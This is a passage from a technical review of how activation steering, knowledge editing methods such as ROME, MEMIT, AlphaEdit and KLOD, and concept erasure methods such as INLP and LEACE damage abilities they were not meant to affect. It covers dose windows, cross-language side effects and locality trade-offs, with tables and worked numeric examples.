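Some steering methods did less damage than the prompt to particular abilities, and steering can reach levels of concept expression that the prompt doesn't. The ranking depends on how much weight each side effect gets, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random weightings. When all weightings were equally likely, the prompt stayed unbeaten in more than 99.8 per cent of them. When a few metrics got most of the weight, that fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore have good reason to prefer steering.

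A composite score can also hide serious harm when an improvement in one metric cancels a loss in another. A developer worried about harmful answers would need to look at the harmfulness metric separately.

The training examples may have made steering look worse than it has to be. The model that wrote them was told to include the concept even if that made the answer less coherent, while the answers without the concept were supposed to address the question naturally. The difference of means between the two sets could therefore steer the model towards irrelevance as well as towards the concept, and better examples might remove this effect. But prompting reduced relevance far less, even though the prompts also told the models to include the concept where it seemed out of place.

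### The same strength on new inputs

Yang and colleagues then fixed one strength for each method, the one that gave the best balance of concept, relevance and fluency. For English, they used 20 instructions for each of 50 concepts, and they gave the models the same instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so a small model's poor Korean doesn't itself count as a side effect. These are some of the results for the smaller model, in points on the 2-point scales:

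| Method | Concept gain, English → other languages | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.314 → 0.309 | 0.265 → 0.606 | 0.260 → 0.578 |
| HyperSteer | 0.793 → 0.800 | 0.343 → 0.721 | 0.156 → 0.446 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 → 1.339 | 0.484 → 0.585 | 0.068 → 0.047 |
| Prompt | 0.957 → 1.029 | 0.111 → 0.197 | 0.014 → 0.016 |

HyperSteer is a separate network that produces a steering vector from a description of the concept. With difference of means, the benefit was almost the same in the new languages, but both kinds of harm more than doubled. For each point of concept gain, relevance fell by about 0.8 points in English and about 2 points in the other languages.

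Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, including the prompts and fine-tuning, 11 lost more relevance in the new languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. Switching to the new languages did less harm to the larger model. With difference of means, it still lost more relevance in the new languages (0.666 points against 0.379), but its loss of fluency rose only from 0.138 to 0.202.

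Anyone who tests steering on one set of inputs and deploys it on another could easily miss this. Suppose a company tunes a vector on English messages and decides to accept a loss of up to 0.3 points of relevance. A difference-of-means vector passes, with a loss of 0.265. The company then opens the service to Spanish and Korean speakers and confirms that the concept still appears as strongly as before. But at the same steering strength, the loss of relevance is now about twice the limit, so the range of acceptable strengths has changed. Doctors face a similar problem when a dose that is safe for most people builds up in a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly.

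This result comes from changing only the language of the input, in two models from one family, so it doesn't show how new topics or longer conversations would affect steering. It is still a good reason to measure side effects again whenever the inputs change, even if the intended effect looks stable.

### Why more steering can mean less effect

The simplest dose curve would have both benefit and harm rising steadily with strength. Real curves can bend at both ends.

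Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes slightly improved abilities it was not aimed at. In the smaller model, certain vectors raised exam scores at low strength. When the researchers reversed the vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the improvement depended on the vector's direction rather than on any small disturbance. The same vector can therefore have a helpful side effect at a low dose and a harmful one at a high dose.

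At high steering strengths, even the intended effect can weaken. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to pirate talk, at strengths from 1 to 20. The intended behaviour typically increased at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. The peak came at different strengths for different behaviours, and a few formatting habits benefited from stronger steering, so a strength that suits one vector does not reliably work for another.

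Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically how strength affects the probability of the next token. They found that some of these effects reverse direction as strength increases, and they observed the same qualitative patterns in eleven models. A toy calculation shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose that only three tokens are possible, with scores of 4, 2 and −2, and that each unit of steering strength adds 0, 1 and 2 to them respectively. A model makes each token's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score:

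| Next token | No steering | Strength 3 | Strength 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 88% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Word that fits and expresses the concept | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| Word tied most closely to the concept, but out of place | 0.2% | 21% | 88% |

Each increase in steering strength raises the fitting word's score, but its probability eventually falls because the out-of-place word's score rises faster. If the same word is the most probable at every position, the text becomes repetitive. Real models have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, and the layers after the intervention transform its effect, so the calculation explains only the general shape of the curve.

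### A window for a single neuron

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) compares the strength of an intervention to a drug dose. A small dose does nothing, a dose inside the therapeutic window controls the model, and an overdose makes it produce gibberish or repeat itself. The intervention acts through one neuron in a layer, which adds its own fixed direction to the activation. One such neuron in a Qwen model switches the reply from English to Chinese, and one in Llama 3.1 8B turns addition into multiplication.

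Let **r** be the activation, **v** the neuron's direction and *t* the dose. The size of the push relative to the activation is

g = t‖**v**‖ / ‖**r**‖

where the double bars mean length. The direction is usually almost at right angles to the original activation, so the cosine similarity between the steered activation and **v** is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

The effect of steering depends mainly on cos θ, where θ is the angle between the steered activation and the steering vector, because later layers rescale the activation and respond mainly to its direction. The behaviour switches when cos θ passes one threshold, and the output collapses when it passes another. Steering can change the behaviour without collapsing the output only if the first threshold is lower than the second.

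Liu puts the threshold for simple switches, such as changing the language, at about 0.3. In the Llama and Qwen families, the output collapses when the push is 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the activation, which gives a ceiling of 0.81 to 0.86. A push between about 0.3 and 1.4 times the activation's length should work. In Gemma models, the output collapses at only 0.31 times the activation's length, which gives a ceiling of 0.30 and leaves almost no room between the threshold and collapse.

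Both models in SteerScope are Gemma models, so its results may be worse than those from other model families. This is uncertain because a vector built from many examples may not behave like a single neuron.

Predicting the window is much harder than describing it. Liu estimated the ceiling for 15 new neurons from the model's weights and its activations on ordinary text, with an average error of 0.14. The trigger can't yet be calculated from the weights, so Liu used typical values for each kind of behaviour. With these estimates, Liu correctly predicted whether a neuron had a usable window for 11 of the 15. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right for 10, so this test is little evidence that the method is useful.

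### Applying the vector during training

The timing of steering may matter as well as its strength. Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts but also make it more likely to hallucinate. Steering against hallucination while the fine-tuned model runs could counter this, but it could also make the model less likely to state facts it learned only recently. If this harm is on-target, meaning that it comes from the intended effect of avoiding unsupported claims, a vector with fewer unintended effects would not prevent it.

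*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative, preventative steering, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights.

The vector is removed before anyone uses the model, so it can't suppress the new facts during use. It could still interfere with learning them, so a developer would have to test the finished model for both hallucination and recall of those facts.

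### Attempts to widen the window

One way to reduce harm at a given benefit is to choose the push more carefully. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST. It keeps the activation's length constant and requires a fixed cosine similarity with the target direction. Many activations meet both conditions, and COAST looks for the one that disturbs other directions least. Instead of counting every disturbance equally, it gives more weight to directions along which activations are large in ordinary text. In symbols, it chooses the new activation **x** to minimise

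(**x** − **h**)ᵀ Σ (**x** − **h**)

where **h** is the original activation and the matrix Σ contains the weights.

Suppose the activation is **h** = (0, 0.6, 0.8), where the first number is the target and we want to raise it to 0.6. The simplest way to keep the length at 1 is to rotate the activation towards the target, which shrinks the other two numbers by a fifth each and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If changes to the second number count nine times as much as changes to the third, COAST would instead give roughly (0.6, 0.57, 0.56), changing the second number less and the third more. The weighted disturbance outside the target falls from about 0.16 to 0.07.

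In tests on four models, COAST kept accuracy on standard exams up to 20 per cent higher than plain vector addition at the same steering success. Nearly all of this gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length. Simple rotation also preserves length, and COAST's average accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of rotation's in every model. Its steering success differed from rotation's by between −0.7 and +2.1 points. The weighting is sensible, but these results give little reason to prefer it to rotation.

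Nguyen and colleagues also report a strong negative correlation between accuracy and their measure of disturbance, below −0.9 on each of six exams. But they obtained the data points by varying steering strength, and raising it both increases disturbance and lowers accuracy. Almost any measure that grows with strength would therefore correlate strongly with accuracy.

A second approach is to give each token its own dose. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, call their version DSAS. At each steered layer, a small classifier estimates how much a token's activation resembles the unwanted kind of text, as a number *p* between 0 and 1. The model then uses

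(1 − p) × original activation + p × steered activation

The method barely changes a harmless token, where *p* is near 0, and steers a suspicious one at nearly full strength. The classifier needs few examples. For toxic language, the researchers trained it on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

They compared methods under a common limit on harm. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, could rise by at most 5 per cent, and the MMLU exam score could fall by at most 3 per cent. Within that limit, the lowest rates of toxic output were:

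| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Difference of means with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% |

This widens the window for the two harms included in the limit. The researchers also steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the continuation turned to computer code. With DSAS at twice the strength, the story continued normally.

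DSAS can only be as selective as its classifier. Where unwanted text closely resembles ordinary text, DSAS could fail as conditional steering did for bias. A developer would also have to check the classifier on new inputs, since its mistakes change the steering dose.

Another approach keeps the same vector and chooses its strength under a strict limit on how far exam scores may fall. *How Far Can You Steer?* applies this to seven behaviours in four models, steering each behaviour up and down, for 56 combinations. The procedure picks the most effective strength at which the lower end of the confidence interval for each of three exam scores stays within a permitted loss. It then tests that strength, unchanged, on new questions. If no useful strength meets the limit, the procedure leaves the model unsteered.

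| Permitted loss on any exam | Combinations steered | Still effective and within the limit on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

The benefit carried over to new questions, where the average effect on behaviour across all the chosen strengths was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. At the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 interventions still worked, but most failed the harm test. Some of these failures may not be real losses, because with around 1,500 questions per exam, chance can easily shift a score by a point. A limit of 3 points looks like the most useful of the three, because it allows almost every intervention and relaxing it further gains little.

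A limit also protects only the exams it covers. At the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which the limit did not cover, fell by an average of 10.24 points. Each combination was tested on only 64 of these problems, and only 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear decline, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular vector.

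Even the intended effect could disappear when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. Steering for and against sycophancy still worked as expected, but the average hallucination score on a 4-point scale rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. The difference is small, and a language model did the scoring without a check against human ratings. Still, a developer could confirm on multiple-choice questions that subtracting the hallucination vector works, stay within the limit, and end up with a model that hallucinates slightly more in free text.

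## Editing single facts and the loss of general abilities

A developer can undo steering by setting its strength to zero, but a knowledge edit makes a lasting change to the model's weights. Each new edit adds its side effects to those of earlier ones, much as some drugs build up in the body. Researchers found that one edit could leave a model unable to write coherent text, even with the first methods for editing single facts, which had looked precise. Newer methods preserve general abilities much better through thousands of edits, but they still alter many facts that should stay the same.

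### Finding where a model stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way to locate facts, called causal tracing, and a way to edit them, called ROME. Their example of a fact is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". Causal tracing takes three steps:

1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
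2. Add random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. It will now probably get the answer wrong.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its recorded value. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carries information about the fact.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery depended on the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that MLP modules in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

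### Writing a new fact into the weights

The last step in an MLP module multiplies a list of numbers, k, by a weight matrix W. ROME treats W as a key-value store, where k is a key that represents the subject and the output Wk is a value that holds the information retrieved about that subject.

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME first averages the tower's key over several short texts. It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Rome" without changing its predictions about what kind of thing the tower is. Finally, it changes the weights so that the key returns the new value:

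W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here v − Wk is the wanted change in the output. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions keys usually take. Of all the weight changes that give the tower its new value, this one disturbs the other stored values least, measured by total squared error. The output for another key m still shifts by v − Wk multiplied by

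(kᵀC⁻¹m) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is the overlap formula for the simplest kind of edit, corrected for directions that many keys share. Suppose the tower's key is (1, 1), another subject's key is (1, 0), and C is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so ordinary keys vary mostly along the first axis. ROME would then shift the other subject's output by a tenth of the intended change, compared with half for the simplest edit.

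MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and those of R are the wanted changes in their values, the update to one layer is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts together, so it can leave a new fact only partly learned where ROME would insert it fully. The matrix C₀ is C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

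Researchers judge edits by four criteria. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they are:

- **Reliability:** the model completes the original prompt with "Rome".
- **Generalization:** it also gives the new answer when someone rephrases the question.
- **Locality:** it still puts the Louvre in Paris.
- **Portability:** it can reason from the new fact, for instance that the tower is now in Italy.

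ROME did very well on the first three measures. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested it on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false facts with questions about neighbouring subjects. After editing, GPT-J rated the new answer more likely than the old one for 99.9 per cent of the original prompts and 99.1 per cent of the paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, it preferred the correct answer 78.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.0 per cent before editing. Plain fine-tuning also taught the new facts, but the figure for neighbouring subjects fell to 10.3 per cent.

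These tests made one edit at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to put 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The edited model got 96.7 per cent of them right, and its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed, falling from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. With ROME, which added the facts one after another, the model answered correctly on only 21.0 per cent of the new facts and 0.9 per cent of the unrelated ones. The unrelated questions were a random selection from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already warned that such questions are a poor test of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect neighbouring subjects.

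### One edit can be enough

None of these tests measured whether an edited model could still summarise a text or solve a maths problem. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA models on eight tasks: reasoning, logical inference, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarisation, recognising names and judging sentiment. They edited the models with four methods, and performance mostly declined as the number of edits grew. In the worst case, a single edit with KN, an older method that modifies individual neurons, reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task.

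ROME can do the same, though rarely. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, made single edits from CounterFact and measured each edited model's perplexity on ordinary sentences, counting anything above 1,000 as collapse. ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. The highest count, 85, is about 0.4 per cent of CounterFact, so an average over many edits would easily hide these cases.

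When an edit caused collapse in GPT-2 XL or GPT-J, its subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada" or "Minecraft". In Llama 2, the subject was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr."

Yang, Sun and colleagues collected the 107 facts that had caused a collapse in at least one model. They then applied these hard edits one after another, and did the same with 107 normal ones. The results for Llama 2 were:

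| | Perplexity | Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | Predicting a passage's last word (LAMBADA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 37 | 78% | 68% |
| ROME, normal edits | 38 | 78% | 67% |
| MEMIT, normal edits | 100 | 71% | 49% |
| ROME, hard edits | 119 billion | 54% | 0% |
| MEMIT, hard edits | 68,500 | 53% | 0% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on PIQA. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 hard edits. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL was an exception, mostly because only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded.

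Locality scores did not reflect the loss of general abilities. After an edit about who makes a product called Motion, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275 and its performance on PIQA was near random. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, gave a locality score of zero but left the model otherwise unharmed. The first result resembles the torcetrapib trial, in which HDL cholesterol improved but patients' outcomes got much worse. Perplexity is a better surrogate for general abilities because it closely tracked performance on the tests.

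### Why the damage builds up

Gu and colleagues blame the damage on excessive changes to the weights, which make the model overfit to the new facts. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20 per cent of the numbers in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7 per cent of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73 per cent had.

The total absolute change grew about sevenfold over those 15 edits. If the edits had been equal in size, it would have grown about fourfold had they pushed the weights in unrelated directions, because many of the changes would have cancelled out, and fifteenfold had they all pushed the same way. This rough comparison, which Gu and colleagues don't make, suggests that successive edits partly reinforce each other or that later edits are larger.

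Weight changes and damage would both grow with the number of edits even if one did not cause the other, so a better test is to shrink the changes and see whether the damage shrinks too. Gu and colleagues did this with RECT, which keeps the 40 per cent of changes that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. The model kept over 94 per cent of its reliability and generalization, and did better on most of the general tasks, though not on sentiment analysis. Yang, Sun and colleagues also found that the weights had changed far more in a collapsed Llama 2 than in a stable one, but did not explain why certain facts cause such large changes.

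Damage can also build up gradually before a collapse. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one fact at a time. Performance on neighbouring facts declined steadily with both ROME and MEMIT. The model also lost facts from earlier edits, almost three times as many with ROME as with MEMIT.

### Keeping edits away from other facts

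ROME and MEMIT try to keep the disturbance to other facts small. AlphaEdit, a method that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present in *AlphaEdit*, tries to remove it. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that these keys don't use. Together, these directions form what they call the null space of K₀. A matrix P projects every weight change Δ into this space, so that

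(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The outputs for all the protected keys should therefore stay the same, however large the edit. In practice the protection is approximate, because almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its weight in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01.

The projection can protect the facts in the sample while changing facts outside it more than an unrestricted edit would. Suppose that the third number is zero in every protected key, and that the new fact has the key (0.6, 0, 0.8). The edit can use only the third number, so it needs a weight change 1.25 times as large as an unrestricted one. The protected facts don't change, but a fact missing from the sample, with the key (0, 0.6, 0.8), gets the full shift meant for the new fact. The simplest unrestricted edit would have given it 64 per cent of that shift.

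Fang and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 CounterFact edits, fit this picture:

| | New answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 8% | 11% | 89% |
| ROME | 64% | 61% | 49% |
| MEMIT | 66% | 65% | 52% |
| AlphaEdit | 99% | 94% | 68% |

AlphaEdit is far better than the older methods, but its score for neighbouring facts still falls by more than 20 points. Its mathematical guarantee applies only to the sampled keys, which may not fully cover the neighbouring facts in the test.

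Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated this experiment and got nearly the same figures for new and neighbouring facts, though not for the quality of the text. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models worse at general tasks and changed how they refused requests, so even edits to plain facts can affect safety.

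Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, found severe damage after far fewer edits. They applied 3,000 CounterFact edits with AlphaEdit to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, and its average score on five tests of general ability fell from 62 to 25 per cent. The average score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights fell from 55 to 18 per cent, and the model learned none of the new facts.

Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. Jeong and colleagues check whether the model predicts the right answer, while the CounterFact score only measures whether the model gives one answer a higher probability than another. The difference in scoring can't explain the loss of general abilities, which probably depends on the model and the settings, so there is no single number of edits that AlphaEdit can safely make. Suresh and Hariharan also found that AlphaEdit's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer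 model families, which they attribute to differences in design.

### Small shifts in the other answers

Jeong and colleagues trace the harm to the model's output probabilities. When developers teach a model a new fact by fine-tuning, the usual training objective rewards a higher probability for the wanted answer and ignores how the rest is divided. An invented example for "The Eiffel Tower stands in" shows the problem:

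| | Rome | Paris | Lyon | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1% | 90% | 6% | 3% |
| Other answers keep their proportions | 85% | 13.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Other answers change proportions | 85% | 1% | 7% | 7% |

The last two rows score equally well under the usual objective. But the edit in the last row has specifically suppressed "Paris", and because the same weights process other prompts, "Paris" may also become less likely as the location of the Louvre. One such shift may do little harm, but the harm can accumulate over thousands of them.

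Their method, KLOD, changes the training objective in three ways. It stops pushing once the new answer reaches a set probability, normally 85 per cent. It penalises changes in the proportions of the other answers. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions for the words of the prompt itself. Jeong and colleagues compared it with LocFT-BF, which fine-tunes the same layer with the usual objective. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, the results were:

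| Model and method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | General abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no edits | 1% | 1% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, LocFT-BF | 100% | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, KLOD | 100% | 47% | 45% | 61% |
| Qwen 7B, no edits | 1% | 1% | 100% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B, LocFT-BF | 100% | 55% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen 7B, KLOD | 100% | 68% | 29% | 50% |

In Llama, KLOD kept general abilities almost intact but still changed more than half of the predictions that should have stayed the same. A method can therefore preserve general abilities and still have poor locality, so a developer has to test both.

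Jeong and colleagues found strong support for their explanation when they removed parts of KLOD. Without the penalty on the other answers, locality in Llama fell from 45 to 9 per cent, while general abilities stayed at 61 per cent. Without either penalty, locality fell to 2 per cent and general abilities to 44 per cent. Stopping at a target probability of 85 per cent therefore achieved little by itself. The target probability works more like a dose, since raising it to almost 100 per cent increased generalization from 47 to 62 per cent but cut locality from 45 to 19 per cent.

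KLOD also preserved locality better than LocFT-BF over much larger numbers of edits. On zsRE, Llama's locality with KLOD fell from over 85 per cent after 3,000 edits to around 60 after 150,000, compared with roughly 30 for LocFT-BF. However, both methods had the advantage of training on the whole set of edits together, in shuffled batches and over several passes. A developer who adds new facts as they come in can't do this and may see more damage.

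### Facts that ought to change and don't

Not every wrong answer after an edit is a side effect. If an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also moves the Louvre, that is off-target damage. If the model's output still places the tower in France, the edit has failed to update a related fact but hasn't changed anything it shouldn't have. As Gu and colleagues note, Cohen and colleagues (2024) call the further changes that an edit implies its ripple effects.

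ROME fails to update even simple consequences of an edited fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues explain that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is because ROME changes the value for one key, and the two sentences start from different subjects.

Editing one fact can also change other facts about the same subject. Since the key represents the Eiffel Tower and not its location, the model also retrieves the new value when someone asks how tall the tower is. ROME's search for the new value protects the model's general idea of the tower, but not every detail about it. Yang, Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence of such changes, especially when the edit is made by fine-tuning.

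Protecting more facts could make edits more likely to leave related facts unchanged when they should change. For example, AlphaEdit's sample of protected facts might include the fact that Paris has a famous iron tower. If the projection works perfectly, the model will still say this after an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. A locality test might count that answer as a success if its designers wrongly classed the question as unrelated to the edit. Portability tests can detect the mistake, but the main comparisons for AlphaEdit and KLOD don't include one.

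### Does locating a fact tell you where to edit it?

Causal tracing is an unusually direct way to test whether understanding a mechanism helps researchers intervene on it. If tracing locates a fact in layer 17, editing layer 17 should work better than editing layer 6. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J reproduced correctly. They traced each fact, edited it separately in nine layers, and compared the strength of the trace at each layer with the success of the edit there.

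The strength of a fact's trace in a layer was almost unrelated to how well edits to that layer worked. In layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse for facts with a stronger trace (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the trace raised this to 94.8 per cent.

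There was little variation in ROME's success for causal tracing to explain, because average success was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last. The poor results in that layer probably account for much of the 94.7 per cent of variance explained by the choice of layer. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods, whose success depended less on the layer. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and an artificial task designed to resemble causal tracing. Even in that task, adding the tracing results explained at most 3.2 per cent more of the variance than the layer alone.

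They also repeated the analysis, measuring success by whether neighbouring facts stayed unchanged, and reached the same conclusion. Knowing where GPT-J stores a fact therefore didn't show where an edit would do the least damage either.

A possible reason is that all layers add to the same running total, so an edit to one layer can outweigh what several others contribute, even if the original fact is stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that tracing finds the ones that happen to do so. Finding where information is present does not show where a change works best. They tested only short factual prompts and models with up to 6 billion weights, so results may differ for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

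Tracing was still useful for designing ROME. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But it didn't help with choosing which layer to edit for an individual fact. A developer using ROME on GPT-J would do better to edit the same early or middle layer every time than to trace each fact and edit the layer that tracing indicates.

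## Erasing a concept and damaging what is correlated with it

Concept erasure targets a whole kind of information, such as gender, while a knowledge edit targets one fact. Because concepts overlap, erasing one can damage another. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, hiding gender also damages information about profession, because knowing who is a nurse helps to tell who is a woman. Researchers now have a formula that hides a concept from every linear classifier with the smallest possible change, but it still harms correlated tasks, and the concept often stays readable in other ways.

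### Two ways to erase a concept

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative null-space projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier to read the concept from the activations.
2. Project out the direction that the classifier uses, so that every activation has the value zero along it.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and project out its direction too.
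4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common answer.

One round of INLP is rarely enough to remove a concept. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to remove gender from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. At first, a linear classifier could separate male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly. After the researchers removed ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "he" and "she", the classifier was still right 80.7 per cent of the time. Ten rounds of INLP reduced its accuracy to 54.4 per cent, and 35 rounds reduced it to 49.3 per cent, which is no better than chance.

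*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single formula, based on a theorem about averages. A linear classifier can't improve on a constant guess, by the usual training objectives, exactly when every group has the same average activation. To hide gender it is therefore enough to make the averages for women and men equal. With two groups, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − d (a·(h − μ)) / (a·d), where a = Σ⁻¹d

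Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Of all linear edits that make the two averages equal, this one moves the activations the smallest average squared distance.

INLP can remove far more dimensions than LEACE to erase the same concept. To erase parts of speech from one layer of BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions per activation, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than chance. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already reported that a single projection along the difference between averages hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less.

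### Nurses and surgeons

Suppose a company sorts applications from 50 women and 50 men, all of them nurses or surgeons. Each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and the second is 1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon. Eighty per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men are nurses, so the correlation between gender and profession is 0.6.

| Group | People | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | LEACE |
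|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 40 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.4) |
| Female surgeons | 10 | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.6) |
| Male nurses | 10 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1.6) |
| Male surgeons | 40 | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −0.4) |

If INLP's first classifier uses only the first number, which encodes gender, the projection sets that number to zero and leaves profession untouched. But a new classifier can still predict gender from profession with 80 per cent accuracy. That is better than chance, so INLP also removes the second number, and with it all the information about profession.

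LEACE does less damage. The average woman is at (1, 0.6) and the average man at (−1, −0.6), so LEACE subtracts (1, 0.6) from every woman's activation and adds it to every man's. After the edit, the second number averages 0.64 for nurses and −0.64 for surgeons, down from 1 and −1, so 36 per cent of the profession signal is gone. In this set-up the share removed is the square of the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.9 LEACE would remove 81 per cent.

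Removing the same direction with an orthogonal projection would also make the averages equal, but it would remove 53 per cent of the signal in the second number. The choice of projection matters only for parts of a model that nobody retrains afterwards, such as the later layers of a language model. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear classifier fully retrained after the erasure makes the same predictions whichever of these projections was used.

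When a task gets worse after an erasure, the harm is on-target if the task needed the concept and off-target if the erasure also removed something else. In either case, the concept may survive in a form that the check can't detect. LEACE's 36 per cent could be either, depending on what the company wants to remove. If it wants to remove everything that helps to predict gender, the loss is on-target, because profession helps to predict it. If it wants to remove only gender itself, the loss is off-target, and INLP's first round was the better result, even though it fails the usual check.

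LEACE passes that check because women and men now have the same average. But every female nurse is at 0.4 and every male nurse is at 1.6, so anyone who knows an applicant's profession can tell their gender from this value. He et al. prove that whenever task and concept are correlated, no erasure can hide the concept from linear classifiers both in the whole population and within each task group without also destroying the linear signal for the task.

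### How much of the loss is on-target?

Ravfogel and colleagues measured the cost of erasure at different levels of correlation. Their classifier judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and they used INLP to hide whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. They varied the share of happy tweets in African American English, and made the sad tweets the mirror image:

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy before INLP | Accuracy after | Gap between dialects, before and after |
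|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% | 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% | 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
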